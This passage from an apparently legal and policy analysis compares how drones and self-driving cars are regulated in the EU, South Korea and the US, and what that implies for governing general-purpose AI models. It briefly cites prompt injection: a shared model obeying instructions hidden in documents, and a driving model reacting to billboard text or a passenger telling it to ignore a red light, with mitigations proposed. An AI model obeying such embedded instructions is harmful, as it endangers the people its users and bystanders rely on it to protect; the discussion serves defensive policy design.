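Enforcement may be harder for drones because people can order small ones directly from sellers abroad, while carmakers import through a few large companies that can file declarations. Inside Unmanned Systems expects regulators to pursue manufacturers, importers and distributors rather than individual buyers.

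### IEEE 7009

IEEE 7009, a standard published in 2024 by a global association of engineers, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. It sets out methods for testing how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, so the standard can apply to both a drone that must land and a van that must stop.

There is little sign that drone or car regulators rely on IEEE 7009. The EU's main rules for flying drones and for fully automated cars date from 2019 and 2022, before the standard existed, and drone operators in Europe use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The proposed Part 108 would let drone makers use industry standards that the FAA accepts, so the agency could choose to accept IEEE 7009.

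The standard might have more influence through the courts. Borson and Xu pointed out that judges can use a voluntary standard to decide whether a manufacturer was careless. Under the Product Liability Directive, a published method for finding fail-safe defects could also make it harder for manufacturers to argue that nobody could have discovered one. Once someone had been hurt, a common design standard could therefore affect both drones and self-driving cars without a regulator adopting it.

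### Remedies compared with safety design

The four tests give the following results:

| Rule | Covers both machines | Specific enough to check | Enforcer | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes, after an injury | National courts | Yes, but new |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have | Yes, for courts | National courts | Withdrawn |
| Estonia's kratt law | Would have | Never settled | Never settled | Dropped |
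| Data protection law | Yes | Mostly, through documents | Data protection authorities | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only some drones | Partly, with technical standards | National market authorities | Main duties not yet in force |
| American supply controls | Only through separate rules | Yes, by origin | Commerce and the FCC | Yes, with exemptions |
| IEEE 7009 | Yes | Yes, through testing | None, as it is voluntary | Yes, but little official use |

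The binding rules that have applied to both drones and self-driving cars give people a remedy or protect their personal data. None of the general laws sets a common standard for how the machines must avoid collisions or reach a safe state.

One likely reason is that a court looks at a single accident that has already happened, so the law doesn't have to define a safe landing or a safe stop in advance, whereas an inspector who approves a machine before launch needs to know what counts as a pass. Another is that liability and data protection law don't take approval away from aviation or vehicle authorities, who therefore have less reason to resist.

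Some design duties can also apply to both machines. The GDPR requires organisations to assess privacy risks before they start filming, and that assessment doesn't depend on how the machine moves. Cybersecurity duties should apply to both for much the same reason, yet the Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars. Two of the proposed remedies also failed, so the difference isn't simply between remedies and design. With so few laws to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of a rule's subject from the effect of the institutions that existed before it.

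Remedies also work badly when the company can't afford to pay, a problem Kovac warned about. The Product Liability Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them to.

Compensation can also depend on the sector rules. Suppose a driverless car hits a wheelchair user because its training data had too few pictures of wheelchairs. If EU car law required suitable training data, a court could presume a defect once the injured person proved that the carmaker had broken the rule. Without such a rule, the injured person would need another way to prove the defect, such as the carmaker's own records or an obvious malfunction, because the AI Act's data requirement doesn't bind carmakers.

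## What the evidence implies for general-purpose AI

Drone law and car law could support an argument for governing all of AI by sector:

- Governments set safety rules for drones mainly through aviation law, and for self-driving cars mainly through vehicle and road law.
- General laws reached both machines mostly on compensation and personal data, while the AI Act left them out of most of its requirements.
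- Safety rules stayed with the sectors because they depend on details that specialist regulators understand, such as where a drone can land.
- Other uses of AI depend on similar details, so governments should leave them to sector regulators too.

The account of current law is accurate, but the explanation is only partly right. Physical differences explain why a drone's landing and a van's emergency stop need separate rules, but not why British law would treat someone who oversees drones as a pilot and someone who oversees driverless vans as a company's employee. If aviation and vehicle authorities kept control of safety rules largely because they already had it, their example is weak evidence about a technology that no authority regulated before. The conclusion also moves from what governments did to what they should do, as Borson and Xu did with path dependence.

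In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, makes a broader case for adapting law to each use of AI. He starts with the history of the car. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of at least three, one walking ahead with a red flag, and limited speed to four miles an hour. Cars survived such laws, and injury law, insurance and safety regulation gradually came to cover them. Park thinks most harms from AI resemble problems that already exist in each field, so a uniform package of requirements will often demand too much.

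Park's alternative differs somewhat from sector law, however. It would separate the training of a model from its use for a task, and give each kind of task its own aim. Autonomous systems would have to be safe, while systems that allocate things such as jobs would have to be fair and explainable. Drones and self-driving cars would presumably both count as autonomous systems, so this scheme would group two machines that sector law treats separately.

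### Models without a regulator

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why general-purpose AI models can do such varied jobs. The developer of a language model hides words in a large amount of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. The model learns patterns of language that are useful for many jobs. Other companies can then adapt it with some extra training, called fine-tuning, without knowing how its maker built it.

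Vehicle and aviation authorities already had legal powers over cars and drones when software began to drive and fly them. No equivalent authority existed for general-purpose models when they arrived. Consumer and data protection agencies can act against almost any company, but only on matters such as misleading claims or misuse of personal data.

The maker of a general-purpose model supplies many industries. Suppose a hospital's triage software, a bank's loan tool and a delivery company's dispatch system use the same model, and the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Three regulators might each discover the flaw and order the organization they supervise to work around it. The model's maker could fix it for everyone, but none of the three regulators supervises the maker.

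In transport, too, one company may sell the same sensor to carmakers and drone makers. Sector law mostly handles this by making the manufacturer of the finished machine responsible for its parts. That works for sensors because a sensor has one job and its errors can be measured. A bank that uses a general-purpose model can't test it nearly as thoroughly, because the bank knows little about the model's training and uses only a small part of what the model can do.

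Some harms involve no regulated product. A criminal might use a model to plan a cyberattack, or steal the model itself. Sector regulators could protect particular targets, such as hospitals, but would have no obvious power to require the model's developer to prevent the misuse.

### A small and similar sample

Drones and self-driving cars are also too alike to represent AI in general. Both are physical machines with an identifiable manufacturer, operate in public places that governments already control, and have accidents that people notice. International agreements constrain the rules for both. The EU excluded both from the AI Act for largely the same reason, the way it writes transport law, so the two exclusions are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

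Evidence from other fields is mixed. The EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements but left medical devices in. It had earlier combined its separate telecoms rules into one framework. Data protection law has always covered nearly every industry. These examples suggest that the subject of a rule and the institutions already in place matter more than whether a technology is new.

The transport cases are better evidence about AI that controls other dangerous machines than about general-purpose AI. Like a drone, a surgical robot or an automated crane has a manufacturer, a particular setting in which it is used and usually an inspector. A general-purpose model has a manufacturer but is not tied to a particular setting.

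### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. They contrast these models with AI that does one task, such as scoring loan applicants, choosing job candidates or screening tenants. Those systems all raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so a general law for them makes sense. General-purpose models can do the same jobs, but they can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. A children's story might be unsuitable for its readers, a legal draft might cite invented cases, and the code might contain security flaws.

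A rule for the model itself has to ignore these details. According to Wang and colleagues, all the uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used in training. Regulators like such features because they are easy to measure, but they are often poor indicators of harm, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Testing has the same difficulty. An evaluator of a loan-scoring system knows what the system should predict, what information it will receive and how to repeat the test. An automated driving system is harder to test, but its operational design domain limits the roads and weather that an inspector has to consider. A general-purpose model has no such limits. Evaluators often test such models with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues think good scores are weak evidence of how the models will perform in real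 work.

A general law seems to suit narrow AI better than general-purpose AI, although the words suggest the opposite. This is a good argument against asking one authority to approve a model as safe for every use. A medical regulator is much better placed than a single authority to judge whether a model's advice on drug doses is accurate enough for a hospital.

Existing agencies already do some of the work of governing general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines and similar instruments. Twenty-five of them each covered a single field, such as health or elections, and together contained 97 of the 382 provisions counted. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert told the researchers that chatbots on Chilean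 commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

These figures count texts and don't measure their effects, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no sector instruments at all. Chile's consumer agency also deals with many industries, so its success is partly an example of general law. But even without a new AI statute, the agency changed how companies used a general-purpose technology, which supports the argument for regulating uses.

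The argument is less convincing where the company using a model can't see or correct the problem. Wang and colleagues allow for this by recommending that technical measures be used "sparingly" and that the whole chain of companies and circumstances leading to a harm be considered. A regulator can require a model's maker to keep records, warn its customers and protect the model from theft without predicting every use. A hospital regulator would also find it easier to judge a medical product if the model's maker had to explain the model's known weaknesses.

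### The EU's duties for model makers

The AI Act puts such duties in a separate chapter from its high-risk requirements. Under Article 53, the maker of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this information to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
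- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

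The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the high-risk requirements but not the duties for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026).

According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, exclusive responsibility for products built on general-purpose models when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the product. National authorities remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where a specific sector supervisor exists. The EU therefore used the same law to return machinery to its sector rules and centralise the supervision of many chatbots. This is better evidence about general-purpose AI than the exclusion of cars, because the legislators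 considered both kinds of technology and chose a different approach for each.

The model duties do fairly well on the tests of a workable cross-sector rule. They apply whichever industry uses the model, and they have a single enforcer, although the Commission must give the AI Office adequate staff and money, according to Parliament's summary. They have also survived one major revision of the Act. An inspector can check whether documents exist, but "systemic risk" is harder to check, and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the kind of technical measure that Wang and colleagues distrust. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet that the duties prevent harm.

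### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) took effect on 22 January 2026 and was meant to be a lighter version of the EU's law. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first fully implemented horizontal AI law, since the EU is still phasing in its own.

Unlike the EU, South Korea included transport in its AI statute. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems. Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results where technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep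 records. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is largely holding off on investigations and fines for the first year.

The science ministry then narrowed the law through a decree and guidelines. Among cars, only those at Level 4 and above count as high-impact, and the guidelines also list self-navigating ships and aircraft. Self-driving cars and ships that comply with their own sector laws are exempt from some or all of the duties for high-impact AI. Park's list of exemptions doesn't include aircraft, so a fully autonomous aircraft might have to meet both sets of rules. This probably matters little for now, because few aircraft fly without anyone able to intervene.

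The ministry said that few systems apart from Level 4 cars currently count as high-impact. These cars are therefore the clearest current example of high-impact AI, and they can meet many of their obligations through vehicle law. Even though South Korea's legislature put cars into its general AI law, it still relies on sector law for much of their regulation. But South Korea copied much of the EU's design, so this isn't an independent test.

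South Korea has also had trouble defining who owes what to whom. Park gives the example of hiring software that a developer makes, a reseller sells and a company uses on a job applicant. EU law would protect the applicant, while the Korean ministry's guidelines treat the hiring company as the "user" whom the law mainly protects. The guidelines also protect railway companies more directly than passengers. Aviation and vehicle law rarely have this problem, because they have long distinguished makers, operators, passengers and bystanders.

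A similar gap affects loans. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports lawyer Kang Ji-won's concern that a bank using its own AI to assess borrowers might claim that it provides loans, not AI, and so owes applicants no notice. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said the Act did too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators when AI acts by itself or moves in the physical world. Jeong wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, as flight recorders do.

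The Act has separate rules for the most powerful AI. A company must assess and reduce risks, and monitor safety incidents, if its system meets three conditions: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the technology is state of the art, and the system could have a broad and serious effect on people's safety or rights. Park found that no Korean model had reached this level, though estimates suggested that a few American ones had. It is less clear whether an ordinary general-purpose model counts as high-impact AI. If it does, its maker could be responsible for uses it cannot control. The presidential council on AI strategy has asked the ministry to exclude such models explicitly.

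Park is a member of that council and had argued for a more context-specific law for years, so his criticism isn't neutral. But other developments also suggest the country is still looking for a balance. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). In November the council decided that ministries should generally amend the Act and existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The country may therefore rely more on existing law for ordinary cases while taking more control of a few powerful models.

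### The argument for restraint

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw a different lesson from self-driving cars. They argue that Congress made a serious mistake in 2017 when it failed to pass two bills that would have created a federal framework for self-driving cars and overridden some state rules. They don't blame the bills' opponents for all of the more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024, but they argue that delaying safer technology also kills people, and that the public never connects those deaths with the delay.

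They fear that lawmakers will repeat the mistake with AI, since more than 1,500 proposals are pending across the United States. They want Congress to stop states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading models. States could still pass laws that support national policy, for example by setting up programmes to teach people about AI.

Regulators should count the harm of delay. But the bills would probably have saved far fewer lives than the total suggests, because converted cars with pedals already needed no federal approval and companies still had to develop the technology before they could deploy it widely. The safety evidence also comes largely from Waymo.

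Even if Frazier and Thierer are right about the harm from delay, their argument concerns how strict the rules should be and whether Congress or the states should write them, so it doesn't help much in choosing between cross-sector and sector law. The failed bills were sector laws, because they covered only cars. A reader who accepts the argument could want light rules for each industry or a single light law for all AI. A national policy on the development of leading models would be cross-sector, because it would apply whatever industry later used the models.

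### A general-purpose model that drives or flies

The two approaches overlap when a general-purpose model controls a vehicle. Suppose a developer trains a model on text, images and video. A carmaker fine-tunes it to steer and brake using camera images, and a drone company fine-tunes it to fly deliveries. Wang and colleagues would still regard both versions as general-purpose AI, because fine-tuning modifies an existing model rather than building a new one.

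| | Check on the car | Check on the drone | Duties on the model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval, including the driving system | Operational authorisation, or certification for the riskiest flights | Documentation and information for customers, and more for models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | Vehicle law, which can replace some or all high-impact duties | Aviation law, and possibly high-impact duties if nobody can intervene | Risk management for the most powerful systems |
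| United States | Self-certification, with no federal standard for driving | FAA approval, or the maker's declaration and an operating permit under the proposed Part 108 | No general federal AI law, but a California law covers the largest developers |

Read literally, the EU AI Act's exclusion of cars and drones doesn't affect the separate duties of a model's developer, who would have to tell a carmaker using the model about its abilities and limits. The Act would then indirectly influence software that drives a car. If one group of companies made both the model and the car, the AI Office would supervise the model, but vehicle authorities would probably keep control of the driving system under the exception for sector supervision.

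The sector regulators could use many of their existing methods. A test of whether a car stops for a child doesn't depend on where the car's software came from, and neither does a drone's ground risk under SORA.

Some risks of using a general-purpose model to drive a car would be harder to regulate. A model trained on text might respond to words on a billboard, or to a passenger who asks it to ignore a red light. A car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, usually covers roads and weather but not everything the model might read or hear. A vehicle authority could require the carmaker to block spoken requests, test the car with misleading signs, and use one fixed version of the model, so that the developer couldn't change the car's behaviour without a new check.

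Now suppose the developer releases an update that makes the model worse at recognising people partly hidden behind fences, and both companies adopt it after their own tests. A car hits a cyclist, and a week later a drone lands on someone in a garden. The vehicle authority can seek a recall, and the aviation authority can ground the drones. But if they don't share their findings, neither may realise that the accidents have the same cause, and other companies may keep using the update in warehouse robots.

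An authority responsible for the model could connect the accidents if someone reported them to it. The AI Act requires makers to report serious incidents only for models with systemic risk, so the duty might not cover a smaller model. Lawmakers could fill this gap by requiring any company that puts a general-purpose model in a safety-critical machine to report suspected model faults to its sector regulator and the model's maker. The maker would then have to warn its other customers. Vehicle and aviation authorities would still decide whether the repaired car and drone were safe enough to return to service.
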